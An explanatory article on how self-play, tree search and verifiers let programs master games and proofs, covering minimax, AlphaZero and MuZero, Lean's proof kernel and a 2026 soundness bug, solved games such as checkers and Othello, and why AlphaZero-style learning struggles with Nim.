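# Which tasks self-play and search can master, and what verification has to do with it

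## What are self-play, tree search and verification?

Self-play and tree search are methods that computer programs use to get good at games and, more recently, mathematics. In self-play, a program trains on experience it generates by playing against copies of itself or by posing and solving its own problems. In tree search, a program explores possible sequences of actions, branching at each choice, before it settles on one. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines the two, and it reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go starting from only the rules. Both methods need a verifier, which is any procedure that judges whether a proposed solution is correct or how good it is.

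Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show all of this. Suppose X opened in the top left corner, O took the centre, X took the opposite corner and O took the top edge. It is X's turn, and the numbers mark the empty cells:

```
X O 3
4 O 6
7 8 X
```

### States, actions, policies and values

The marks on the board and whose turn it is make up the state. An action is a legal move, so X has five actions here. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns exactly the state that follows; teaching slides from UC Irvine (2012) call this the transition model. A simulator for noughts and crosses takes only a few lines of code. A program can use it to try a move, look at what follows and take the move back, as often as necessary. The final result is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

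A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Brown University's *Adversarial Search* defines it as a function from states to actions, but learning programs mostly use policies that give a probability for each possible action. A beginner's policy might put 20% on each of the five cells. A good policy puts nearly all the probability on cell 8, because O already has two marks in the middle column and completes it next turn unless X plays there.

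The value of a state is its expected final result, which depends on who is playing. After X plays 7, for example, O can win by playing cell 8. If O moves at random and X finishes the game correctly, O plays 8 one time in four and loses otherwise, so the value for X is +0.5. If O never misses a win, the value of the same state for X is −1.

### Self-play

Self-play exploits, roughly, the gap between those two numbers. At the start of training, both sides move more or less at random, and cell 7 looks like a decent move for X. Then the program, playing O, learns to take cell 8. The estimated value of 7 drops, and the program, playing X, stops choosing it. Nobody had to supply a stronger opponent or a list of good moves. The opponent improved because it was the same program. The sequence of opponents or problems that a learner meets is its curriculum, and in self-play the curriculum gets harder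 as the learner gets better.

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), followed this pattern. One program chose the moves for both players, and the only outside feedback was the final score under the rules.

In a standard textbook exercise, a noughts-and-crosses learner plays itself instead of a random opponent. *Introduction*, a page of worked answers, predicts that both sides eventually learn optimal play and the true value of every state. That is plausible for a game this small, but only if both sides keep trying moves that currently look bad. A program that settles early on one opening may never see most of the board positions, and its values for those positions will stay as they were at the start.

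### Tree search

Tree search works at the moment of choosing a move. The textbook procedure is minimax, which the UC Irvine slides set out in four steps:

1. Generate the whole tree of possible continuations, down to the ends of the games.
2. Give each finished game its score.
3. Pass the scores back up the tree, taking the highest score wherever X chooses and the lowest wherever O chooses.
4. At the top, play the move with the highest score.

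In the position above, cells 3, 4, 6 and 7 score −1, since O answers each with cell 8. Cell 8 scores 0, because careful play from both sides then leads to a draw. So X plays 8, and the state has a value of 0.

The same procedure works from the empty board. The 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses pass through only 5,478 distinct positions (765 if rotations and reflections count as the same). An ordinary computer can easily search them all and show that perfect play leads to a draw. This makes noughts and crosses a solved game, meaning that its result under perfect play is known from a proof or exhaustive computation.

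Most interesting games are far too large for this, according to the Brown notes. The usual remedy is to stop the search at some depth and use an estimate, such as a learned value, in place of the true score. A learned policy can also narrow the search to a few likely moves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the kind AlphaZero uses, grows its tree through repeated simulations and runs more of them on branches that look promising.

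### What a verifier can judge

A program could verify at least three things about a game, and some are much harder to verify than others. People often say that games are easy to verify without saying which of these they mean.

One thing a program can verify is the final result of a game. To see who won at noughts and crosses, it checks eight lines for three matching marks, which is fast and gives an indisputable answer.

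Another is a single step, such as whether a move was the best one available. This can't be read directly from the rules, and the final result can be badly misleading. Suppose X plays 7, O overlooks a win in the middle column and blocks at 4, and X completes the bottom row. The verdict "X won" is correct, but 7 was a blunder. A program that treated every move in a won game as good would learn from this game that 7 was a good move, though the error should be corrected over many games against improving opponents.

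We judge the step by looking for the opponent's best reply. Although cell 7 threatens to complete both the left column and the bottom row, and O can block only one of them, the search rejects it because O can reply at cell 8. This is search-based verification, which means judging a claim or a solution by searching for a refutation, a counterexample or a proof.

Confirming that a move is safe is harder than refuting it, though. One good reply by O is enough to refute cell 7, but to confirm that cell 8 is safe, X needs an answer to everything O might do. If O takes 3, 4 or 6, X takes 7 and wins. If O takes 7, X takes 3; after that, if O takes 4, X wins at 6, and if O takes 6, X takes 4 and the game is drawn. X needs six prepared answers in all, and in a larger game the list can be astronomically long.

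The remaining target is a finished object, such as the list of answers, a filled-in Sudoku or a mathematical proof. The verifier only needs to know whether the object meets the requirements, not how anyone arrived at it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei uses Sudoku as a prime example of a task that takes a long time to solve and very little time to check. Computer scientists use the word certificate for extra information that lets a verifier confirm an answer quickly. The six answers are a certificate for the claim "cell 8 does not lose", which takes some searching to establish from scratch but which a reader with the answers can confirm in under a minute.

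### Exact and imperfect verifiers

An exact verifier never errs. The check for three in a row is exact, and so is full minimax. Any other verifier is imperfect to some degree. For example, a program could rate X's moves by counting how many lines X could complete on the following turn. This rule would often pick good moves in noughts and crosses, but in this position it gives cell 7 a score of two and cell 8 a score of one, so the program prefers the move that loses.

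Imperfect verifiers are common outside games. Wei gives the example of coding problems, where a good set of test cases lets anyone check a program quickly without reading it. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. An answer key for a mathematics competition checks only the final number, not the reasoning, so a lucky guess is marked correct.

Whether a check is exact is separate from how much computation it takes. Minimax would be an exact judge of chess moves, but no computer can run it to the end. Counting threats takes very little computation and is sometimes wrong. For some tasks, an exact check exists but saves no work. Wei mentions adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as long as computing it.

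Exactness is also relative to a specification, the precise statement of what counts as a correct solution. For noughts and crosses, the specification is the rules, which are undisputed. For software or a theorem, writing the right specification can be a large part of the work.

### Formal proofs and Lean

Outside of games, the closest thing to an exact verifier for difficult work is a proof checker. A formal proof is written in a language strict enough for a small program to check every step. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created and which dates from 2013, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A user states a theorem and then applies tactics, which are small programs that change the current hypotheses and goals (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement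 learning*). Together, the tactics produce a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. A separate component, the kernel, then checks that term. The main reason to trust the kernel is that it is small and has no other job. According to Lean's reference manual, every tactic's output has to pass through the kernel, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. It therefore doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a language model or a random process wrote the proof. Users who doubt the kernel can export the term and run a different checker on it.

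The vocabulary of noughts and crosses fits a proof in progress quite well. The state is the set of hypotheses and remaining goals, an action is a tactic, Lean is the simulator, and the game ends when no goals remain. Slides from Lean (2026) make the same comparison: "Tactics are like game moves." But the kernel's check on a step is more like checking that a move is legal than checking that it is good. A valid tactic may not help finish the proof, so finding the ones that do still takes search.

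Lean is very close to exact, with a recent exception. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a bogus AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The developers' account, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces this to a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False" and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour.

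Lean also has a stricter procedure for proofs that might be deceptive, which according to Lean's manual include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A tool called comparator checks that the theorem matches a trusted statement, and it can run the proof through several independently written kernels. The July bug could get past comparator even though one of those kernels, nanoda, did not have it. The release note from Lean (2026) explains that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which had also been fixed by then.

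Things have looked good since then. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones in the public test suite at Lean's Kernel Arena. This is not a guarantee, because a test suite only covers the tricks that somebody has thought of, but it seems reasonable to treat Lean as exact for most purposes.

Even when the kernel establishes that a formal statement has a proof, a person still has to read the statement and its definitions to judge whether it means what its author intended.

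### Two hypotheses

One common view, which we can call the exhaustive-search hypothesis, is that self-play and search can master any task a computer can search exhaustively. The reasoning is that games are finite, so a program with enough computing power can work through all the possibilities. The main rival is the easy-checking hypothesis, that the size of the search matters less than how easy it is to check a solution. Its best-known version is Wei's "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task depends on how verifiable the task is.

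Noughts and crosses cannot show which hypothesis is right because it meets both conditions: a computer can search the whole game, and checking eight lines shows who won. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires tasks that meet only one condition. Before anyone can test the easy-checking hypothesis, it also has to be clear whether "easy to check" refers to the final result, each step or the finished object. In chess, a program can immediately recognise checkmate, but calculating the exact value of an opening move is far out of reach.

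## How does AlphaZero learn a game from its rules alone?

AlphaZero plays games against itself, using tree search to choose every move. It then trains a neural network to predict which moves the search chose and who won, and the network guides the search in the next batch of games. The network's weights start out random, so the first games are close to random too.

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, one of DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned first from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). After three days of self-play, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

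### The network's two outputs

The network takes a position s and returns a policy p and a value v. The value is for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 to +1.

For chess, the input is the last eight positions plus some facts that the pieces alone don't show, such as whether castling is still legal. The output p covers 4,672 moves, most of them illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. This takes one pass through the network, with no looking ahead.

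### How the search spends its simulations

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. For every move a from a position s in its tree, it stores the network's probability P(s, a), known as the prior, the number of visits N(s, a) and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has reached through that move. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
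2. Expansion and evaluation: it adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The output p supplies the priors for the moves from there, and v supplies the value. If the game is over, the program uses the true score instead.
3. Backup: it goes back along the path, adds one to each N and updates each Q to include the new value. The sign flips at every level, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

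The term U makes the search explore:

U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and k is a constant. U is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move lowers that move's U, while visits to the alternatives slowly raise it. The choice of moves to simulate depends mostly on the priors early in the search and mostly on Q later.

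Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, illustrate the formula with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 on 60% of pulls and the other on 40%. The worse machine's share of the pulls shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, but never reaches zero. The search therefore occasionally retries a move that looked bad at first.

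When the simulations run out, the program converts the visit counts at the root into a new policy, π, in which each move's probability is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to get a variety of positions, and a temperature near zero after that. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any legal move. This partly addresses the risk that the program settles early on one opening and never explores the others.

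### A search that overturns a wrong guess

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give figures for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. They composed an endgame in which the result depends on who runs out of safe pawn moves, much as in the counting game Nim. White is to move. The pawn move c4 wins and a4 loses, but the network's policy prefers a4:

| Move | Prior | Value of the resulting position for White |
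|---|---|---|
| a4 | 50.4% | −0.632 |
| c4 | 20.7% | +0.806 |
| a3 | 15.4% | −0.817 |

We can follow the search by hand if we set k = 1 and start untried moves at Q = 0. Leela's settings differ slightly but lead to the same order. The first visit goes to a4, which has the highest prior, and returns a value of −0.632. The score Q + U for a4 is now −0.632 + 0.504/2, or about −0.38. The score is 0.21 for c4 and 0.15 for a3, so the second visit goes to c4 and returns +0.806. That raises c4's score to 0.95, far above the others.

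From then on the search keeps returning to c4. If the positions further down confirm the value of 0.806, c4 collects 30 of the first 32 visits before a3 gets any. The new policy based on those visits gives c4 about 94%, up from 20.7%. Leela's actual search also switched to c4 within a few nodes.

The correction was possible because the network's policy favoured a4 but its value for the position after a4 was poor, which a single step of lookahead revealed. In another of Zhou and Riis's positions, the correction came from the rules of the game. White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen, but the policy gave the sacrifice only 16% and a tempting knight move 61%. The search turned to the sacrifice after 11 nodes and found the mate after 15. Search doesn't always correct a bad prior, though. In a third position, Leela missed a forced mate in five even after more than a million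 nodes.

### Why search improves the policy

The policy rates moves from the current position alone, while the search looks at later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see and the game is sometimes already over. The network's values for those positions contain errors, but Q averages over many of them, so the errors tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues contrast this with minimax, which carries the largest error up to the root.

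Averaging can make a good move look bad, as Frankston and Howard show with a one-player game. Going left scores 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. With random choices the right branch averages −0.5, so it looks worse than the left, even though going right twice scores 2. The search corrects this because it also chooses its moves inside the branch. As it learns to avoid the −3, the average for the right branch climbs towards 2. In Frankston and Howard's variant of the algorithm, 1,003 simulations end with 98.4% on the right.

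There is also a more exact account of what the visit counts represent. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that they track the policy y that maximises

q · y − λ · KL(p, y)

The first term is the expected value of playing y, according to the search's Q values. The second penalizes moving away from the network's prior p, using KL, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the new policy stays close to the prior after few simulations and follows the search's values after many.

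AlphaZero's new policy is not guaranteed to be better than its old one. In classical policy iteration, a program computes the exact value of its current policy and uses it to look one step ahead, and the resulting policy is provably never worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not cover lookahead from an arbitrary value estimate. AlphaZero's estimates are approximate, so we know that it improves only from observing it in practice.

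AlphaZero can improve little or not at all with training when it runs too few search simulations per move. In experiments on 9×9 Go in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AlphaZero with two simulations per move won 7% of games against a fixed opponent early in training and 8% after four times as much training. With four simulations per move, its win rate rose from 16% to 61%, and with eight, it rose from 20% to 69%.

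A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, changes how the search picks and discards candidate moves at the root. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), this guarantees improvement even with a small search budget. But *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds only if the value estimates are reliable.

### Training on the search's output

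After each game, the program stores three things for every position: the position s, the search's policy π, and the final result z for the player to move. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result and the real one. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player wins, this term is 0.64. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's policy and the network's, and it is lowest when they match. In the Leela position it would start at about 1.56, and it would fall to 0.28 if the network learned to reproduce the search's 94% for c4. The last term reduces overfitting by discouraging large weights. Its constant c was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

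AlphaZero trains its value output on z, the final result, which is exact for the game as a whole but a crude measure of any particular move. It trains its policy output on π, which comes from search and gives each move its own probability, but can be wrong. When a player blunders and still wins, AlphaZero trains the policy towards the moves that search rated highly, rather than reinforcing the blunder because of the win, and search had a chance to find the blunder's refutation. The exact check on final results is therefore only part of the feedback, and search provides the evaluation of individual moves.

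Training on π makes the next search stronger in two ways. Better priors send fewer simulations to bad moves, so the same 800 reach deeper into the good lines. Each simulation also returns a more accurate value. The next search starts roughly where the previous one finished, and its output becomes a better training target.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to do in a single pass much of what would otherwise take search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the final network without search by playing the move it gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of an early AlphaGo that did search, running on 176 graphics processors. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games, so search still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger.

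The same researchers also trained an identical network to imitate human players. It correctly predicted 54% of professional moves, compared with 49% for the self-play program, but the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within a day. Training on search results apparently produced stronger play than training on human games.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently arrived at the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and called it expert iteration. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slow tree search, the expert, which then uses the network to guide its search. They applied it to 9×9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

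Their experiments tested both halves of the loop. A search guided by an apprentice beat the plain search in 97% of games, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Apprentice networks from late in training comfortably beat the slower search-based experts from earlier on. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, in 75% of games at equal numbers of simulations. By their estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as this program. DeepMind's later AlphaProof runs a similar loop on proofs in Lean.

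### The results of 2017

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) generating games and 64 newer ones training the network. Each copy went through 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions. They then played 100-game matches, at one minute per move, against the champion programs Stockfish and Elmo and against a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training:

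| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, but chose them much more carefully. Stockfish at that time relied on very fast search and evaluated positions with hand-designed features.

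A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a longer chess match against Stockfish, with three hours per side and 15 extra seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. It also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of the thinking time.

These comparisons depend on hardware, since AlphaZero ran on TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors. Leela had repeated AlphaZero's success against the 2016 version of Stockfish on hardware like AlphaZero's, but Zhou and Riis found that it ranked slightly below that version on popular rating lists in August 2021. The newest Stockfish, which by then combined its traditional search with a neural network for evaluating positions, ranked well above both.

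### What the method started with

"From the rules alone" is accurate in that AlphaZero had no human games and no advice on strategy. But the rules came as a working program, and board games supply a good deal more than rules. The method relied on at least seven things:

1. The simulator was exact, so the search never explored an impossible line.
2. The final score was exact as well. For Go this took a choice of specification: human scoring is ambiguous if play stops before the borders of the territories are settled, so the developers used a version of the rules that a computer can always apply.
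3. Every game ended. The developers made sure of this by cutting off games that ran too long, which in chess and shogi counted as draws.
4. Both players had full information. Nothing relevant was hidden from either side, so one position had one value.
5. There were two players with opposite interests. A single number v could serve both of them with a change of sign.
6. Play was cheap and practically unlimited. AlphaZero could lose millions of chess games in an afternoon at no cost except electricity and computer time.
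7. The opponent always had matching strength. If one side won nearly every game, z would hardly vary and the value would have little to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games against the current best, and replaced the best only if the new network won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played its latest network against itself.

The sixth condition was important because AlphaZero learns inefficiently. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) attributes some of the heavy computation to starting every self-play game from the opening position. Programs that start some games from mid-game positions learn faster. In the 9×9 Go experiments, a newer method called KLENT reached AlphaZero's level with a fifth to a quarter of the simulator calls. The 2017 version of AlphaZero would be a poor fit for a task where each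 attempt costs money or takes a week.

### What MuZero could do without

DeepMind tested some of these conditions by removing them in MuZero. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules in all three uses with a model that MuZero learns itself.

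MuZero uses a learned function to convert the board or screen into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The hidden state doesn't have to encode the board in a form that anyone could read back. A second learned function takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third gives the policy and value for a hidden state. The tree search then runs much as in AlphaZero, except that it doesn't use the rules below the root. In training, the program runs the model for five steps along the actions it took in play, and corrects the model's errors in predicting the policy, value and reward.

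This worked about as well as having the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, which award points along the way. That removed two more items from the list, because these games have one player and so no opponent to defeat or keep at matching strength.

An experiment on Ms. Pac-Man supports the idea that search drove the learning. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search-based training with a standard method without search, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Six simulations per move were enough for effective learning, even though the game has eight possible actions, so the minimum useful amount of search seems to vary a lot between games.

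MuZero searched without an exact simulator, but it still needed one to generate the games it learned from. During play, an environment that followed the true rules supplied each new observation, the legal moves at the root of the search, and the actual rewards or final score. MuZero also needed a lot of data. The main version used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, and another version reduced this to 200 million by searching old positions again with a newer network.

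A learned model can also limit how much search helps. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than those in its training, but in Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model.

The original MuZero assumed that each action has one definite outcome, and it did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists successors that relax some of its requirements. Stochastic MuZero handles chance events, Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous sets of actions, and EfficientZero learns from much less play.

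## Does it take a game that can be searched exhaustively?

Self-play and search can master a game that can't be searched exhaustively, as AlphaZero showed in chess and Go. Chess has around 5 × 10^44 legal positions, by John Tromp's estimate. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1994 thesis by Victor Allis for the figure of about 10^172 possible states in Go. If AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess lasted 150 moves on average, counting both players, it reached superhuman play after examining around 5 × 10^12 positions, or about one in 10^32.

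Superhuman play is much weaker than a solution, though, and solved games make the difference clear.

### What it takes to solve a game

There are at least three levels of solution, according to Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*:

- Ultra-weak: we know the result of perfect play from the starting position, but not necessarily how to achieve it. In Hex, for example, a short argument proves that the first player can win on a board of any size, without supplying the moves.
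- Weak: we also have a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position with a reasonable amount of computation.
- Strong: we know the result of every position that can arise in play.

| Game | Positions | Status | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Weakly solved in 2007 (a draw) | About 10^14 calculations over 18 years |
| Othello | 10^28 | Weakly solved in 2023 (a draw) | 1.5 × 10^18 positions searched |
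| Chess with up to 7 pieces | Over 4 × 10^14 | Strongly solved in 2012 | Every position tabulated, in about 140 terabytes |
| Chess | 5 × 10^44 | Unsolved | – |
| Go | 10^172 | Unsolved | – |

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers with dozens of computers that ran almost continuously from 1989. For Othello, Takizawa used a supercomputer and a modified version of an existing program, Edax. The proof started from the 2,958,551 distinct positions that have 50 empty squares. Takizawa had Edax predict their results, then picked out 2,587 predictions that would together prove the opening position a draw. Confirming those meant solving 1.5 billion positions further into the game, and all 2,587 predictions were correct. At the search speed Takizawa gives, the whole job would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

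Even this was far from exhaustive, since the program searched only about one in every 6.5 billion positions in the game. It used alpha-beta search, a version of minimax that skips branches that can't affect the result. As in noughts and crosses, a proof that Black can at least draw needs an answer to every move White might make, but only one good move for Black at each turn.

The chess endgame tables, by contrast, cover everything within their limits. A program can build them by working backwards from the checkmates. Ken Regan's blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes the seven-piece tables, which Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev computed on Moscow State University's Lomonosov supercomputer. Some wins take over 500 moves, if we ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Regan notes that no chess program of the time would find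 many of those moves without the tables.

### What a solution guarantees

Programs usually reach superhuman strength long before anyone solves the game. The checkers program Chinook won a world championship open to humans and machines in 1994, 13 years before checkers was solved. In Othello, Logistello beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 in 1997, 26 years before Takizawa's proof.

The solution adds a guarantee against every possible opponent. Takizawa's program will never lose from the standard starting position, but it may let an opponent who blunders escape with a draw, because the proof guarantees only a draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) reserves the term "ultra-strongly solved" for strategies that also improve the chances of beating a fallible player. A superhuman program, by contrast, exploits nearly everyone's mistakes but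 comes with no guarantee.

Takizawa concludes that a proof can't skip positions just because one side seems to be far ahead. This is part of why the guarantee takes so much computation. Much of Takizawa's computation went into positions where Edax's quick estimate showed a clear advantage for one side. Some of these took a very long time to search, possibly because the estimates are badly wrong for positions that rarely occur in real games. AlphaZero routinely skips positions that look decided, which is a large part of why it can play chess at all.

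### A small game with a simple formula

The exhaustive-search hypothesis also predicts that self-play and search will master any game small enough to search completely. Nim is the best-studied counterexample.

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In 1901, Charles Bouton published a formula that says who is winning and which moves win. We write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying, so each column of the total is 1 if the column has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. The total is called the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 5 and 7:

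```
3    0 1 1
5    1 0 1
7    1 1 1
     -----
     0 0 1
```

The nim-sum is 1. The player to move can win whenever the nim-sum isn't zero, and the winning moves are the ones that make it zero. Here that means flipping the last binary digit of one heap's size. All three sizes are odd, so taking one counter from any heap works.

Suppose we take one from the heap of 3, leaving 2, 5 and 7, which have a nim-sum of zero. Any move by the opponent changes exactly one heap, which changes at least one column, so the nim-sum can't stay at zero. We can always return it to zero. If the opponent cuts the 7 to 4, for example, the nim-sum becomes 3, and we cut the 2 to 1. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last counter.

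Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps start with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on, up to 9, 11 or 13. These are tiny games:

| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

The last column shows how often the network correctly judged whether the player to move was winning, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. The policy was also much better than random at choosing winning moves with five heaps, but barely better with seven. An ordinary laptop could solve the seven-heap game by minimax in seconds.

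More search sometimes made up for the poor network. In one six-heap position, the four moves with the highest priors all lost, but the search had moved most of its visits to the winning move by 65,536 simulations. More search failed in an apparently easier position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, over a thousand for every position in the game, the winning move had received only about nine visits.

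This happens largely because a move with a tiny prior gets very few visits unless its early results look good. If the value network also scores the positions after that move too low, the early results won't look good and the search is unlikely to return to it, even though reading the game out to the end would be easy.

### Why Nim is hard to learn

Zhou and Riis trace the difficulty to parity, or whether a count is odd or even. Each column of the nim-sum is a parity. If one heap is hidden, we usually can't infer anything about who is winning from the others. In chess and Go, part of a position is more informative. A player who is a queen ahead on the visible part of a chessboard is probably winning, and a network can start from rough associations like that and refine them. In Nim, a network has very little to refine until it has learned nearly the whole rule.

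Self-play makes this harder by supplying noisy labels, because a player in a winning position often loses in the near-random early games. In earlier experiments by Zhou and Riis, networks trained with a modest share of wrong labels did no better than guessing at the parity of moderately long strings. A network that can only guess guides the search badly, and the search then produces training targets that are little better, so the loop has no basis for improvement.

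Two control experiments support the parity explanation, at least on the five-heap board. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for every position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's, though the value table did no better than the value network. In the second, they kept the network and the heaps but assigned each heap to one player, and players could take counters only from their own heaps. Parity no longer matters in this version, because the best strategy is to take one counter at a time to avoid running out of moves. The program learned this strategy within ten training iterations.

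The tables also suggest a limited defence of the exhaustive-search hypothesis. With enough games, a program could presumably memorise all 3,840 positions, and minimax doesn't need to learn anything. But neither approach would help with a large Nim board, where the formula is still easy to apply. If exhaustive search alone determines the moves, the learned policy and value contribute nothing.

### Champions and experts

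The program's results against earlier versions of itself made it look better than its network's accuracy would suggest. Its Elo rating rose quickly with five heaps, rose more slowly with six, and levelled off with seven after about 420 iterations. In the opening position with five heaps, the policy gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%.

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every legal position that can arise. The two levels correspond roughly to weak and strong solutions, but they describe a player's ability and don't require a proof.

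Their clearest example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. A champion only has to know to take both counters from the heap of two. After that, every move removes a single counter, so neither player can make a mistake. An expert would also have to handle positions where the heap of two is still there and some of the others are gone, which requires telling whether the number of single counters is odd or even. A program that always plays the right opening doesn't need to learn this.

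Win rates are only partial evidence of the first kind of mastery, since a match never includes every opponent. For a test closer to the second kind, Regan proposes giving AlphaZero positions from the chess endgame tables and seeing how often it finds the full truth. Go has fewer proved positions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) offers proved solutions to local problems as a standard for AlphaZero-like programs. It also notes that ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that human beginners learn.

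### How much depends on the small network?

The experiments were small. Zhou and Riis used a modest recurrent network, which reads the board as a sequence, and ran the simulations on eight processors. If each of some 500 iterations used 100 games, as their description suggests, the program trained on about 50,000 games, roughly a thousandth of AlphaZero's total for chess. They did not test a wide range of architectures or newer variants such as Gumbel AlphaZero, and they say they are not trying to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim. I expect a bigger training run would do much better with seven heaps, perhaps just by memorising positions.

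A follow-up by one of the two researchers, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), suggests that the form of the input also matters a great deal. Riis trained ordinary networks, without self-play, on Nim with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, which allows about 10^24 positions. The training data was a million examples labelled with all the winning moves, so the labels had no noise.

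A network given only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time. A similar network that was also given the previous board reached over 99.99%. The previous board always had a nim-sum of zero, so the second network only had to find the heap the opponent had just changed and cancel the change, rather than add up all 20 heaps.

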